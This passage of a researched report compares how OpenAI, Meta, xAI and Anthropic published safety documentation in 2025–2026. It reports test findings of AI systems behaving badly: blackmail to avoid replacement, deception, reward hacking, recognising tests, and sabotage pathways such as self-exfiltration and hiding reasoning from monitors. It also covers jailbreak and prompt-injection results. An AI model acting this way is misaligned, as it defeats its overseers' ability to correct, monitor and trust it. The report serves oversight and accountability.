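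The instruction-hierarchy score matters mainly to businesses. OpenAI trains its models to put system messages first, then instructions from an application's developer, then those from the user. In the tests, the model must, for example, tutor a user in mathematics without giving away the answer, or avoid revealing a password. GPT-4.1 followed the system message in 71% of the conflicts with a user. eWeek gives a range of 0.50 to 0.85 across the models on the hub, so GPT-4.1 is in the upper half. A company building a customer-service assistant would want to know that the model followed the user instead in more than a quarter of such conflicts, especially because OpenAI had marketed GPT-4.1 on how well it follows instructions.

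All this was new public information, and some of it was unflattering. A card describes a model at launch, but OpenAI goes on changing the model afterward, and it can update the hub to show results for the version people are using. Differences between versions had already caused trouble for OpenAI with o1, a reasoning model from 2024, because it had run some safety tests on a near-final version. Johannes Heidecke, its head of safety systems, told CNBC that the later changes were too small to require new tests, but admitted that the company could have explained the difference more clearly.

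OpenAI promised to update the hub "periodically", and Wiggers (2025) reported in *OpenAI pledges to publish AI safety test results more often* that updates would come with "major model updates". OpenAI set no schedule and did not define "major".

### What the hub leaves out

The hub has no dangerous-capability results. It shows how often GPT-4.1 invents facts about people, but not whether it helps a novice with a pathogen, how it does in hacking exercises, or how OpenAI rated it under the Preparedness Framework. OpenAI did publish GPT-4.1 results for two of the 20 kinds of test in the Deep Research card, both measures of software engineering. They appeared in the launch post as selling points, without the risk assessment that accompanies them in a card.

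The hub also gives little detail on methods. OpenAI explains there that an automatic grader scores most answers, but doesn't give the grader's error rate. This matters for StrongReject because OpenAI had noted in the Deep Research card that the test's metric, goodness@0.1, is more sensitive to grader noise than plain accuracy. The hub doesn't describe any outside testing, and its tests cover only text.

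The four groups also don't cover all everyday harms. That spring OpenAI had to withdraw an update to GPT-4o because the model had become sycophantic, flattering users and agreeing with them too readily. This was probably the company's best-known safety failure of the season, and the hub opened shortly afterwards without a test for sycophancy.

OpenAI acknowledged these limits, describing the hub as a "snapshot" of a subset of its tests, for people to read alongside system cards and Preparedness assessments. That advice is sensible for GPT-4o or o3, but GPT-4.1 had no system card. Anthropic later included GPT-4.1 in joint tests with OpenAI that *Technology Magazine* described, but those tests covered matters such as deception and resistance to jailbreaks, and did not supply the missing Preparedness rating.

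The hub is thus better than a system card for comparing models and can replace the card's routine score tables, but not its sections on catastrophic risk, safeguards or how the company decided to release the model.

### GPT-5 and the disappearing test set

OpenAI returned to its older practice with GPT-5. Its *GPT-5 System Card* (2025) is dated 7 August, the day the model was released. The card focuses on two models, a fast one (gpt-5-main) and one that reasons at length (gpt-5-thinking), and compares each with its predecessor.

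OpenAI treated gpt-5-thinking as High risk for biological and chemical weapons and switched on the corresponding safeguards, though it said it had no definitive evidence that the model had reached that level. In February it had written that its models were close to this threshold, so outsiders could follow the change by comparing the two cards. METR and Apollo Research, another evaluation group, also published findings on OpenAI's models.

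The card covers several subjects missing from the hub, including sycophancy and deception. GPT-4o scored 0.145 for sycophancy and gpt-5-main scored 0.052 (lower is better). When OpenAI gave models a browsing task with the browsing tools disabled, o3 misrepresented what had happened in 61% of cases and gpt-5-thinking in 11%. OpenAI also reported that gpt-5-main, the fast model, did significantly worse than GPT-4o on threatening hate speech and was worse at following the instruction hierarchy.

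OpenAI wrote in the card that it planned to stop publishing its standard test set for harmful content "in the near future", because recent models scored almost perfectly on it. GPT-4.1, for example, scored 0.99. OpenAI replaced the set with Production Benchmarks, which use long conversations that resemble real use. The change affects anyone who wants to track safety over time.

Saturation is a good reason to change a test, because readers learn almost nothing when every model scores 0.99. OpenAI handled the change properly in this card by publishing results on both the old and new sets for the GPT-5 models and their predecessors. By December it was reporting Production Benchmarks for GPT-5.2 and reminding readers that the earlier set had become saturated. OpenAI had built the new set around cases that its existing models handled badly, so the error rates are deliberately higher than in average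 use. A reader who saw 0.99 for GPT-4.1 and a lower number for a later model could easily conclude that OpenAI's models had become less safe.

The jailbreak scores are harder to follow across documents. OpenAI reported accuracy on StrongReject for Deep Research, which scored 0.93, but reported goodness@0.1 on the hub. In the GPT-5 card, it went back to counting safe answers, separately for four kinds of harm, and gpt-5-thinking scored between 0.995 and 0.999. GPT-4.1's 0.23 cannot be compared with the Deep Research or GPT-5 scores. The GPT-5 card doesn't provide a retrospective baseline for GPT-4.1 either, because its main comparisons are with GPT-4o and o3.

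### Addenda and the Deployment Safety site

After GPT-5, OpenAI increasingly documented new models by amending older cards. It published an addendum for GPT-5.1. For GPT-5.2, which came out on 11 December, it published *Update to GPT-5 System Card* (2025), which describes the company's approach to safety as "largely the same" as for the two previous releases. A week later, OpenAI published *Addendum to GPT‑5.2 System Card* (2025) for the coding model GPT-5.2-Codex.

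An addendum can contain substantial safety information. The one for GPT-5.2-Codex states that the model does not reach the High level for AI self-improvement, which is more than OpenAI ever published about GPT-4.1. It also includes the usual conversational safety scores, though OpenAI cautions that they do not reflect the real-world risk of a coding model. But to learn what safeguards apply to GPT-5.2-Codex, readers have to go from its addendum to the GPT-5.2 update, and sometimes to the original GPT-5 card. Readers of Google's Flash model cards have to trace information back through earlier documents in much the same way.

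Addenda and updates became OpenAI's usual format for safety documents. In June 2026, OpenAI's safety page linked to 14 safety documents going back to the spring of 2025, according to ConductAtlas's record of the page. Eight were addenda or updates, five were full system cards and one was a technical report.

By then that page was directing readers to a separate OpenAI site, *Deployment safety*, which holds the cards as web pages. Recent entries include a full card for GPT-6 Cyber and an addendum to the GPT-6 Astra card for a later model, GPT-6.1 Terra. OpenAI has also published a short summary for non-specialists, the *Safety overview* for GPT-6 Astra, which opens with the finding that the model had reached the Critical level in cybersecurity. The card for GPT-5.6 plots results against the amount of reasoning a model does, whereas the 2025 hub gave a single number. These documents are more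 informative than anything OpenAI published about GPT-4.1, and they cover the kind of in-between release that had no card in April 2025.

The fate of the first hub is less clear. OpenAI added tests to it after launch. A tutorial, *OpenAI Safety Evaluations Hub*, lists the Production Benchmarks and a revised SimpleQA, which were not among the original tests. In October 2025, OpenAI's *Keeping users safe in the age of AI* still listed the hub among the company's safety measures. But the links that ConductAtlas recorded in June and August 2026 lead to the Deployment Safety site, with no mention of the older hub. OpenAI does not seem to have announced the hub's closure, and there is no good evidence that the company was still adding results to it in late 2026.

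Old results can still be found, but they need to be read with some care. GPT-4.1's scores survive in press reports from launch week, including VentureBeat's coverage and eWeek's *OpenAI Launches GPT-4.1 in ChatGPT, Responding to Strong User Demand* (2025). The Deep Research card exists in two versions, which differ. OpenAI's original PDF has a table of six risks, such as prompt injection and loss of privacy, with the protections against each. On the Deployment Safety site, the same introductory sentence is followed by a table of capability thresholds that includes "AI self-improvement", a category OpenAI did not use in the February card. The table appears to come from OpenAI's April 2025 revision of the Preparedness Framework, made seven weeks after the card's date. This is probably a file conversion error, but someone reading only the web version could believe that OpenAI had judged Deep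 Research against thresholds it had not yet adopted. Text copies of the web version also lack the numbers for several score tables that are complete in the PDF.

The older cards are now slightly harder to find. ConductAtlas' *OpenAI Safety Standards* (2026) records that on 5 September OpenAI removed several links to cards and technical reports from its safety page and added a "Load more" button. ConductAtlas rated the change low severity, which seems right as long as the documents stay online.

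### The four questions for OpenAI's three releases

| | Deep Research | GPT-4.1 | GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Was a document available at release? | No | No | Yes |
| How late was it? | 23 days | 30 days for the hub scores; no card ever | Same day |
| What did it contain about dangerous capabilities and methods? | Ratings in four categories and 20 kinds of test | No ratings, and little on methods | A precautionary High rating for biological and chemical risk, with tests under the Preparedness Framework |
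| Did what was missing become public elsewhere? | Yes, in the delayed card | Only the everyday safety scores, on the hub | The card left no comparable gap |

Only GPT-4.1 fits the idea that documentation moved elsewhere, and only in part. Its scores on refusals, jailbreaks and hallucinations appeared elsewhere within a month, early enough for most developers deciding whether to build on it. The dangerous-capability results did not appear in any of these places. GPT-4.1 left ChatGPT on 13 February 2026, according to OpenAI's *Model Release Notes*, but it stayed in the API, so ten months after launch developers could still build products on a model without a published Preparedness rating.

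## Meta's Llama 4 and xAI's Grok: thin or absent reports

Meta and xAI documented the safety of their flagship models poorly in 2025. Meta released Llama 4 with about one page on severe risks. xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, had no safety report for Grok 3 and released Grok 4 without one. OpenAI could point out that GPT-4.1 was weaker overall than o3, which had a full card, but Meta and xAI could not make a similar argument about their flagships.

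### Llama 4: one page on severe risks

Meta announced Llama 4 in April 2025. According to *The Llama 4 Herd* (2026), a set of technical notes on the models, Meta released the weights of two versions, Scout and Maverick, and only previewed a third, Behemoth. Weights are the numbers a model learns in training, and anyone who downloads them can run the model on their own hardware. Meta put the model card for Maverick on Maverick's download page at Hugging Face, a site for sharing models.

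The Future of Life Institute counted 14.5 pages in Meta's Llama 4 model card when printed from a browser, with one page on frontier risks. OpenAI's card for o3 and o4-mini, from the same month, has 16 pages on those risks.

Meta listed three critical risk areas in a passage that ConductAtlas quotes: weapons (chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear and explosive), child safety, and help with cyberattacks. Meta wrote that it had run expert-designed tests of whether Llama 4 could meaningfully help malicious people plan or carry out an attack with these weapons, but it did not describe the tests. For cyberattacks, it wrote that it had tested whether the model could automate attacks and find and exploit vulnerabilities, using threat modelling (working out how an attacker would proceed) and challenges built around the skills an attacker would need. It gave no scores for either set of tests.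 The Future of Life Institute found nothing in the card on automated AI research or deception.

Meta also did not say which risk category Llama 4 fell into under its own Frontier AI Framework, which has moderate, high and critical thresholds. In the framework, Meta promised to stop developing any model that reached the critical threshold and could not be made safer, and not to release a high-risk model until safeguards had reduced the risk to moderate. Readers could therefore infer from Llama 4's release that Meta judged the remaining risk moderate or lower, but not whether the model had reached the high threshold before safeguards.

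The missing results are hard to find anywhere else. The Future of Life Institute cited only the model card for Llama 4, while for Google and OpenAI it also listed documents beyond the card, such as the stealth paper and the Safety Evaluations Hub. In a later comparison, which includes models from the autumn of 2025, it still recorded no framework classification for Llama 4 and no methods for the weapons tests. *The Llama 4 Herd* reviews the model's "publicly described safeguards", so it can't add test results that Meta did not publish.

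Llama 4's report was therefore thin by the standards of its rivals. Determining whether it was also a decline requires comparing it with what Meta had published about earlier Llama models, rather than with OpenAI's reports.

### Can outsiders test an open model themselves?

Meta has one possible defence that OpenAI and Google do not. Because it released the model's weights, outsiders don't have to take the company's word. They can test the exact version that Meta released, repeat the test years later, and publish the result without asking permission. They can also train the model further to bring out hidden abilities or remove its refusals, which ARC could not do when it tested GPT-4.

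Some outsiders did test Llama 4. Lakera's *Meta Llama 4 Scout Risk Report* gives Scout an overall risk score of 88 out of 100, where higher is worse. Scout failed completely against three kinds of indirect attack, including one that overrides the model's instructions. These results are useful to a company building a product on Scout. But Lakera is a security vendor with an interest in showing that models need protection. Its tests also concern attacks on the model's instructions, so they don't show whether Scout could help someone make a weapon.

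The severe-risk tests are also the hardest for outsiders to reproduce. Developers rely on specialists and on questions that they keep private for good reason, and few outside groups have either. Even a well-funded group could only establish what Llama 4 can do. It could not learn what Meta knew before the release, what results would have led Meta to withhold the model, or whether anyone at the company argued for withholding it. Behemoth, the largest of the three models, was not available for download.

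An outside test of one Llama 4 application shows little about the protections in another, because each developer decides whether to add Meta's protective tools. Microsoft's *Llama 4 Scout 17B 16E Instruct*, the model's page in its Azure catalogue, says developers should add these tools, which include Llama Guard and Prompt Guard.

Timing probably matters most, because Meta can't recall weights that people have already downloaded. The developer of a closed model can withdraw it or add a filter if a tester finds a dangerous ability. Open weights make later testing easier, but they also make pre-release evidence more important, which the card lacked.

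### Grok 3 and the launch of Grok 4

The Future of Life Institute found no relevant model card for Grok 3 and no safety evaluations in xAI's announcement of it. xAI later wrote in the Grok 4 card that previous generations of Grok would help with serious crimes and that attackers could hijack them with injected instructions. This presumably includes Grok 3, but xAI gave no figures and had already replaced Grok 3 by then.

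xAI presented Grok 4 on 9 July 2025. As reported in Axios' *xAI debuts Grok 4, "smartest AI in the world"* (2025), Musk called the model "better than Ph.D. level" during an hour-long demonstration. Nobody on stage mentioned that Grok had posted antisemitic remarks the day before and called itself "MechaHitler". Willison, who thought xAI would have to do much better if it wanted developers to build on Grok, noted that Grok 4 did not even have a model card.

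Grok 4 still had no safety report on 17 July, according to *Elon Musk released xAI's Grok 4 without any safety reports* (Nolan, 2025). xAI did not answer Nolan's questions about whether a system card existed or would be published. The company had never publicly joined the White House commitments, so the claim that it broke a promise depends on the Seoul commitments, which xAI signed but which set no deadline for reporting on a model.

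Samuel Marks, a safety researcher at Anthropic, called the lack of reporting "reckless". He wondered which tests xAI had run, whether it had run them properly, and whether the results called for more safeguards. Marks works for a competitor, but a system card is supposed to cover these points. Dan Hendrycks, a director of the Center for AI Safety and an adviser to xAI, replied that the company had tested Grok 4 for dangerous capabilities, but he gave no results and didn't answer Marks's questions.

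xAI was more open about its system prompts, the standing instructions that a model receives before a user's message. Users had noticed Grok 4 searching for Musk's opinions before giving its own on political subjects. xAI explained the cause, changed the prompts and shared the details on GitHub, a site for publishing code. Readers can check the exact wording there, which is more than most release reports offer. But a prompt only shows what xAI told the model to do. It contains no evidence of how well the model obeys, or of what it could do for someone who gets around the instructions.

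### The August card

xAI's *Grok 4 Model Card* (2025) is marked "Last updated: August 20, 2025", 42 days after the launch. An earlier version may have existed, but since there was no card on 17 July, xAI published it between eight and 42 days late.

The card is seven pages long without references and has many more results than Llama 4's. Where the table gives a range, Grok 4 scored differently in xAI's consumer app and in the API.

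| Area | What the test measures | Grok 4 | Human experts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Biology | Finding mistakes in laboratory protocols (BioLP-Bench) | 44–47% | 38.4% |
| | Troubleshooting virology experiments (VCT, text questions only) | 60–71% | 22.1% |
| | Multiple-choice questions on weapons-related biology (WMDP) | 87–88% | Not given |
| Chemistry | The same, for chemistry | 83–85% | Not given |
| Cyberattacks | The same, for cybersecurity | 79% | Not given |
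| | Completing hacking challenges without hints (CyBench) | 43% | Not given |
| Deception | Lying under pressure (MASK; lower is better) | 43% | Not given |

Most of these are published benchmarks, so readers can look up how they work and compare the scores with those of other models. xAI removed its safeguards for the biology, chemistry and cyber tests, which is the right way to measure what a model can do. The Future of Life Institute also credits the company with running its final tests on the version it released, whereas Google only partly tested its May revision of Gemini 2.5 Pro.

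In the MASK test, the tester asks a question in a situation where lying would be to the model's advantage, separately finds out what the model believes, and compares the two answers. Grok 4 contradicted its own beliefs on 43% of the questions, despite an instruction in its system prompt to be honest. Under xAI's Risk Management Framework of August 2025, which the company followed in the card, this rate must be below 50% before deployment. Grok 4 met that limit, but xAI did not mention it in the card.

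xAI wrote that Grok 4's biology abilities "significantly exceed human expert baselines", and concluded that the model presents a low risk overall. It based this conclusion on existing controls against weapons proliferation, the model's refusals, and filters that block requests about biological and chemical weapons. The argument could be sound, but the Future of Life Institute found no framework classification in the model card, and xAI put no threshold beside the biology scores. Readers therefore can't tell from the card how capable Grok 4 would have had to be for xAI to reach a different conclusion.

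Much of Grok 4's safety therefore depends on the filters. *AI companies have started saying safeguards are load-bearing*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, calls xAI's claims about its safeguards dubious and objects that xAI explained neither what its "filters" were nor how good they were. xAI did report that Grok 4 answered at most 1% of harmful requests, even when testers used jailbreaks. On a separate benchmark of harmful multi-step tasks, the model complied with 14%.

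xAI also did not test radiological or nuclear capabilities, because it expected government restrictions on the relevant information to limit what models could learn. It cited "third-party testing" as evidence that Grok 4 was worse than a human professional at carrying out a complete cyberattack, but did not name the tester or publish the results.

xAI kept producing cards, including for models that were not flagships. xAI's *Grok Code Fast 1 Model Card* (2025) is dated 26 August, and xAI's *Grok 4 Fast Model Card* (2025) is dated 19 September. Both models were built for speed. OpenAI had thought a card unnecessary for this kind of in-between release in April. xAI's *Grok 4.1 Model Card* (2025), dated 17 November, reports that the company trained the model to be honest, whereas it had relied on the prompt for Grok 4.

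### Both companies in 2026

Meta changed its practice more than any other developer discussed so far. Meta's *Scaling How We Build and Test Our Most Advanced AI* (8 April 2026) announced a new framework and a safety report for Muse Spark, the flagship it launched that day. Meta's *Advanced AI Scaling Framework* covers chemical and biological weapons, cybersecurity, and loss of control. The safety report is dated 28 April, so readers may have waited 20 days for it.

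Meta's *Muse Spark Safety & Preparedness Report* has more than 150 pages, 56 of them on the framework's three risk areas. Meta judged that Muse Spark would probably reach "high risk" for chemical and biological weapons without safeguards, and that safeguards reduced this to "moderate or lower". The report compares many of Muse Spark's scores with those of rival models, including some where Muse Spark did worse. In one set of tests for misaligned behavior by agents, Muse Spark scored 47.7% (lower is better), while GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6 both scored zero. Apollo Research found that Muse Spark recognized when it was being tested more often than any model it had previously examined. Meta investigated and found that this awareness affected behavior in 3 of 20 evaluations, none of which tested dangerous capabilities.

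Meta released Muse Spark as the model behind its own assistant, and in the report it describes how it keeps the weights secure. Meta can withdraw Muse Spark at any time, yet it documented the model far more fully than Llama 4, which it cannot withdraw.

Later releases suggest that this was not a one-off. Meta's *Muse Spark 1.1 Evaluation Report* (2026), dated 9 July, again reports risk before and after safeguards separately. *Muse Wonder* (2026), the launch post for the company's 12 October flagship, has a safety section and links to a model card.

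xAI, which is now part of SpaceX and trades as SpaceXAI, improved more gradually. It published a new policy, xAI's *Frontier Artificial Intelligence Framework* (2025), on 31 December. xAI's *Grok 4.20 System Card* (2026), from April, assesses weapons, cybersecurity and harmful manipulation under that framework.

SpaceXAI's *Grok 4.6 Model Card* (2026), from August, states that the model scores below the framework's safety thresholds on weapons-related knowledge, the kind of statement that was missing a year earlier. The card does not print the thresholds beside the scores, so readers have to look them up in the framework. SpaceXAI says the card's main purpose is to detail what the model can do. About 21 pages cover coding, office work, engineering and similar skills, and 11 cover cybersecurity, biology and safety. Five days after the first version, the company corrected four results, three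 of them on safety. Its changelog lists the affected tests but not the old figures.

The dishonesty score in this card is 1.9%, against 43% for Grok 4. The two figures are not comparable because SpaceXAI now uses a modified version of MASK that no longer counts obvious role-play as lying.

Outside evidence about the safeguards has also improved. LatchBio's *Analyzing Grok 4.6 Safeguards* found that nearly all refusals of biology requests came from the model itself, and very few from blocks elsewhere in the system. SpaceXAI directs readers to LatchBio's full methods and scores. Critics wanted this sort of detail about Grok 4's filters, but it came a year later and concerns a different model.

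SpaceX advertised that its newest flagship, Grok 4.7, achieved record results at blocking malicious biology and hacking requests (Deutscher, 2026, *SpaceX launches Grok 4.7 with long-horizon processing, safety upgrades*). The hacking record is on HackerBench, SpaceX's internal test.

### The four questions for Llama 4, Grok 3 and Grok 4

| | Llama 4 | Grok 3 | Grok 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Was a document available at release? | Yes | No | No |
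| How late was it? | Not late | The Future of Life Institute found no card | Between eight and 42 days |
| What did it contain about dangerous capabilities and methods? | The areas tested, with no scores and almost nothing on methods | Nothing | Scores on named benchmarks, but no framework classification |
| Did what was missing become public elsewhere? | Outsiders can test the weights, but can't recover Meta's own results | Only a remark about earlier Groks in the Grok 4 card | Test scores came in the late card; details of the filters and the outside cyber tests did not |

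None of the three fits the definition of a shift. xAI published Grok 4's test results late, as Google did with Gemini 2.5 Pro's. Meta released Llama 4's card on time but left out its own test results. xAI's record doesn't show a decline either, since it began 2025 with no card for its flagship and ended the year publishing cards even for its smaller models.

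## Anthropic's longer system cards and separate risk reports

Anthropic is the best counterexample to a general decline in 2025. It published system cards with its main releases, as it had promised, and they grew from a little over 40 pages in February to about 148 in September. It also published a separate report in May on its protections against weapons misuse, and another in October assessing the risk that its model Claude would commit sabotage. These reports supplemented cards that already included dangerous-capability results, whereas OpenAI's evaluation hub had to substitute for a missing GPT-4.1 card.

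### What the added pages contain

Anthropic released Claude 3.7 Sonnet on 24 February. Its system card already covered weapons, cyberattacks and autonomy, along with child safety, bias and attacks on models that operate a computer. The card for Claude Opus 4 and the smaller Sonnet 4, published on 22 May, has about 120 pages. Some of the added length comes from covering two models, but much of it is new material on how a model behaves when nobody is trying to misuse it.

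In its alignment assessment, Anthropic looked for deception, hidden goals and attempts at self-preservation. In one invented scenario, Opus 4 was given company emails showing that the engineer about to replace it was having an affair. In 84% of runs, the model threatened to reveal the affair. The card also has chapters on reward hacking, where a model games a test instead of doing the task, and on the model's possible welfare.

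In the Claude Sonnet 4.5 card of 29 September, 65 of the 148 pages are about alignment. They discuss at length how the model often recognised that it was being tested and said so, which makes the other results harder to trust. When Anthropic's researchers suppressed the internal signals associated with this recognition, the model behaved worse in some tests, so the improved scores alone would have given readers too favourable a picture.

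The growth is uneven across topics, though. The page counts overstate how much Anthropic added about biological weapons, because it had already published substantial results on them in February.

### The safeguards report of May 2025

Anthropic's safety framework is its Responsible Scaling Policy. In 2025 the policy required stronger protections, called AI Safety Level 3 (ASL-3), once a model could significantly help people with basic technical training make chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. Anthropic could not rule this out for Opus 4, so it applied the protections as a precaution. On release day it published a 25-page report about them, *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections*.

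The report describes defences against the ways someone could get dangerous help from the model. A user might find a universal jailbreak, a single method that defeats the safeguards across many harmful requests, or a thief might steal the model's weights. Classifiers, which are separate models that screen requests and answers, block weapons-related help. Monitoring and rewards for outsiders who report jailbreaks are meant to catch what the classifiers miss, and security controls protect the weights. Anthropic concluded that these layers together met its standard, which is a weaker claim than that nobody could jailbreak Opus 4.

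A system card's capability tests can't establish any of this. They show how much a model could help someone make weapons, and if it might help a lot, most of the safety case depends on the safeguards against misuse. Readers could also compare the safeguards report with a plan from October 2024, which Anthropic (2026) still keeps on its policy page. The plan described four layers of safeguards: access controls, real-time classifiers, later monitoring, and a rapid response to new jailbreaks.

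Eight days before the launch, Anthropic amended its policy so that ASL-3 security no longer had to stop sophisticated insiders or insiders working for a state. According to the changelog in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), the weapons threat involves many users reaching an unguarded model, which is more likely to happen through a universal jailbreak than through theft, and few employees could steal the weights anyway. The argument is reasonable, but "ASL-3 security" had a narrower meaning on release day than it had two weeks before.

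### The pilot sabotage report

On 28 October, *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (Bowman, Wagner and colleagues, 2025) introduced a document of about 70 pages on a different danger, sabotage. Sabotage here means harmful actions that a model takes on its own and that contribute significantly to a later catastrophe. The document excludes deliberate misuse by people and ordinary faults such as flattery.

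In the report itself, Anthropic (2025) builds the argument in stages:

1. It defines the threat and limits the evidence mainly to what it knew about Opus 4 by 20 August.
2. It defends three general claims. Opus 4 is unreliable on complex tasks that take more than tens of minutes of independent work. It can't reliably hide its reasoning or cover its tracks on complex tasks. And it is unlikely to have dangerous goals that persist from one conversation to the next.
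3. For each claim, it asks whether the model could have produced the reassuring evidence by deceiving its testers.
4. It goes through nine pathways to catastrophe, such as poisoning the training data of future models or copying itself out of the company. For each one it weighs the model's abilities, its goals, the chance that staff would notice and respond, and any obstacles peculiar to that pathway.
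5. It concludes that the risk is "very low, but not completely negligible".

The claim about hiding, for example, draws on SHADE-Arena, a test in which a model gets a harmless main task and a harmful side task, and must complete the side task without getting caught. When Opus 4 wrote out its reasoning first, it could not keep the side task out of that reasoning, so a monitor could easily catch it. To fail on purpose, the model would have had to reliably work out that it was being tested without writing any of that down. Anthropic thought this very unlikely, but admitted that it was not highly confident it had drawn out the model's full ability.

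The Opus 4 card includes a preview of this test but does not name it. The card does not connect the result to an overall conclusion, while the report shows how much depends on it. Anthropic also disclosed that its training had put some pressure on the model's written reasoning, probably discouraging it from revealing harmful information there. This matters because the argument relies on monitors reading that reasoning. Anthropic gave METR further details that it left out of the public version.

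Anthropic published two reviews of the report, one by its own Alignment Stress-Testing team and one by METR, an outside organisation. According to Bowman and colleagues, both teams agreed with the assessed level of risk but doubted some of the arguments and evidence. Both had seen the redacted text, and Anthropic had asked them whether the redactions were appropriate.

The pilot's weakness is that it came out late, 159 days after Opus 4. It covers Opus 4 and 4.1 but not Sonnet 4.5 or Haiku 4.5, which were already available, so anyone deciding whether to use Anthropic's newest models had to rely on their system cards. Bowman and colleagues explain that they put completeness ahead of speed because the pilot was practice for a requirement that no Anthropic model had yet triggered. They called it a "risk report" rather than a "safety case" because they were describing the existing risk, not claiming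 to have met a fixed target.

### How version 3 made the reports regular

When Anthropic launched Claude Opus 4.5 in November 2025, it promised a sabotage report for every later frontier model that was clearly more capable. It published the first of these, for Opus 4.6, on 10 February 2026. Two weeks later, Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026) introduced regular reports on all its public models. The company has since amended the terms several times.

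| Term | February 2026 | By July 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Timing | Every three to six months | The same, but describing the situation up to 30 days before publication |
| Internal models | Those posing significant risks beyond the public models' | Those whose risks from misalignment or automated research significantly exceed risks in earlier reports |
| Grounds for redaction | Law, intellectual property, public safety and privacy, among others | The same, but Anthropic must disclose each redaction |
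| Staff who see the full text | All with regular clearance | At least 200 employees |
| Outside review | Required only for a highly capable model and a significantly redacted report | Also when the Long-Term Benefit Trust, which helps oversee the company, asks for one |

Anthropic must commission an outside review only if a model is "highly capable" and the report on it is "significantly redacted." It could therefore heavily redact a report on a weaker model, or publish one on a highly capable model almost in full, without a review. In February, "highly capable" meant that a model could compress two years of AI progress, at the 2018–2024 pace, into one. "Significantly redacted" means that readers of the public version can't meaningfully judge whether they agree with the conclusions. Anthropic's chief executive, its Responsible Scaling Officer, its board or the Trust can determine that a report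 meets this definition.

When a review is required, the terms are rather good. The reviewer gets a text with only legally necessary redactions, and Anthropic asks for public comments within 30 days. The reviewer may publish any criticism that doesn't reveal confidential information. Anthropic says it doesn't promise a review every time because there are no well-established organisations or procedures for such reviews, so it is treating them as an experiment.

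A six-month cycle could leave a powerful new model without a risk analysis, so the policy also requires one, in the system card or elsewhere, when Anthropic releases a significantly more capable model. Anthropic's *Alignment Risk Update* (2026), dated 7 April, provided this analysis for Claude Mythos Preview. Anthropic corrected it three days later and listed the changes in a public changelog. One change clarifies that testers had attacked only a key component of the monitoring system.

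### The August 2026 report

The first regular report, Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) for February, has 104 pages. The second is longer, at 186 pages, and came out on 14 August, within the six-month limit. It describes the situation on 15 July, 30 days before publication.

The argument had also become more elaborate. The contents list of Anthropic's August *Risk Report* (2026) shows eight main claims about misalignment, up from three in the pilot, and a section on the limitations of the analysis. Anthropic raised its rating of misalignment risk from "very low" to "low". According to Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Risk Report* (2026), the company thought its arguments probably still supported "very low" but chose the higher rating after recent cybersecurity incidents. Because the ratings have no strict definitions, as Mowshowitz points out, readers can follow the reasoning quite closely but can't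 check the final choice of rating.

Some of the content would never have appeared under a rule that ties system cards to releases, because it concerns a model that was not going to be released. Anthropic disclosed an internal system, "Model 2", that was somewhat more capable than Mythos 5, its strongest model at the time. Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026) reports that the company did not plan to release it.

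Anthropic also reported several of its own failures. In multiple training runs, it had accidentally exposed models' written reasoning to the process that rewards them, which can teach a model to hide its thinking. The company estimated that this affected 5.1% of training episodes for Mythos Preview and 0.2% for Opus 4.6. It had previously believed it had removed almost all such exposures, but then found more.

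Another failure bears directly on the May 2025 safeguards report. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* reports that from that month until April 2026, Anthropic did not run its blocking classifiers on conversations with contractors who gave feedback on its models. Mowshowitz says roughly 50,000 contractors were involved and traces the gap to an "internal use" label on their traffic. Anthropic thought the direct risk was low and was more worried that similar mistakes might exist. In the same chapter, it revised its February rating for biological and chemical weapons from "very low" to "low".

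For almost a year, readers of the safeguards report had incomplete information about where the classifiers were running, and they could not have discovered this from the text. But the public learned about the omission only because Anthropic kept publishing reports and was willing to include embarrassing material.

### The company's own account

In *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis for the research organisation GovAI, Williams and Freund object that Anthropic still sets its own goals, judges its own progress and decides what to redact. They suggest that if there are too few qualified reviewers, Anthropic could help increase their number by committing to work with them.

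Outside review has had some effect. METR reviewed the February report's section on automated research, although the policy did not require it, and concluded in *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026) that the section did not adequately support its finding of very low risk. METR (2026) later published an updated review and expected Anthropic to revise the public report as they had discussed. The public version alone was inadequate, and a reader without METR's access to private material might not have realised it.

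The August report got a lighter check. The Trust had not asked for a review when Anthropic published the report. More than two months later, METR reviewers Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) published *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. They worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the report and called their work relatively lightweight. Anthropic could veto publication or redact the review, which it could not do if its policy required the review. It made no redactions, and the reviewers did not change their conclusions during Anthropic's checks. They expected future reviews to have different terms.

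A company that reports candidly may still leave some questions unanswered. Casar (2026), a member of the US Congress, wrote to Anthropic about cybersecurity incidents that it disclosed in July. In a second letter on 2 September, he called its reply "insufficient". The company had not released the logs he wanted or said how often its internal models had acted outside their authorised environment in the past year. Raw records like these would let someone check the company's account of itself.

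### Looser commitments

Version 3.0 of Anthropic's policy made the risk reports regular but weakened the company's other promises. It dropped the implication in earlier versions that Anthropic would pause development if it could not keep risks acceptably low. It also moved protection against theft by the best-equipped states into a list of recommendations for the whole industry.

Anthropic's old policy required an "affirmative case" once a model could do the work of an entry-level researcher at the company, and the pilot had been practice for writing one. Anthropic would have had to explain how it had reduced misalignment risks to acceptable levels. Under version 3.0, it has to describe the risk and give its reasons for going ahead, but the risk does not have to be acceptable in absolute terms.

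Anthropic's main reason for the change is that catastrophic risk depends on every developer. It argues that if it stopped development while less careful companies continued, those companies would set the pace and it would lose its ability to do safety research. Williams and Freund add that under the old policy, admitting that a model had crossed a threshold could trigger burdensome measures or a pause, which gave Anthropic an incentive not to admit it. The two writers disliked the revision at first but came to think that being honest about constraints was better than retaining a commitment the company would not honor.

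Mowshowitz is more critical in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*. He objects that nothing in the new policy stops a release, and that readers have to trust Anthropic to decide whether its own argument is strong enough. But he agrees with Holden Karnofsky, who led the rewrite, that a report is more likely to be honest and complete if it can't block a release. The August disclosures fit that view. The looser policy is grounds for serious criticism of how Anthropic manages risk, but it doesn't show that the public learned less.

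### Could the reports thin the cards?

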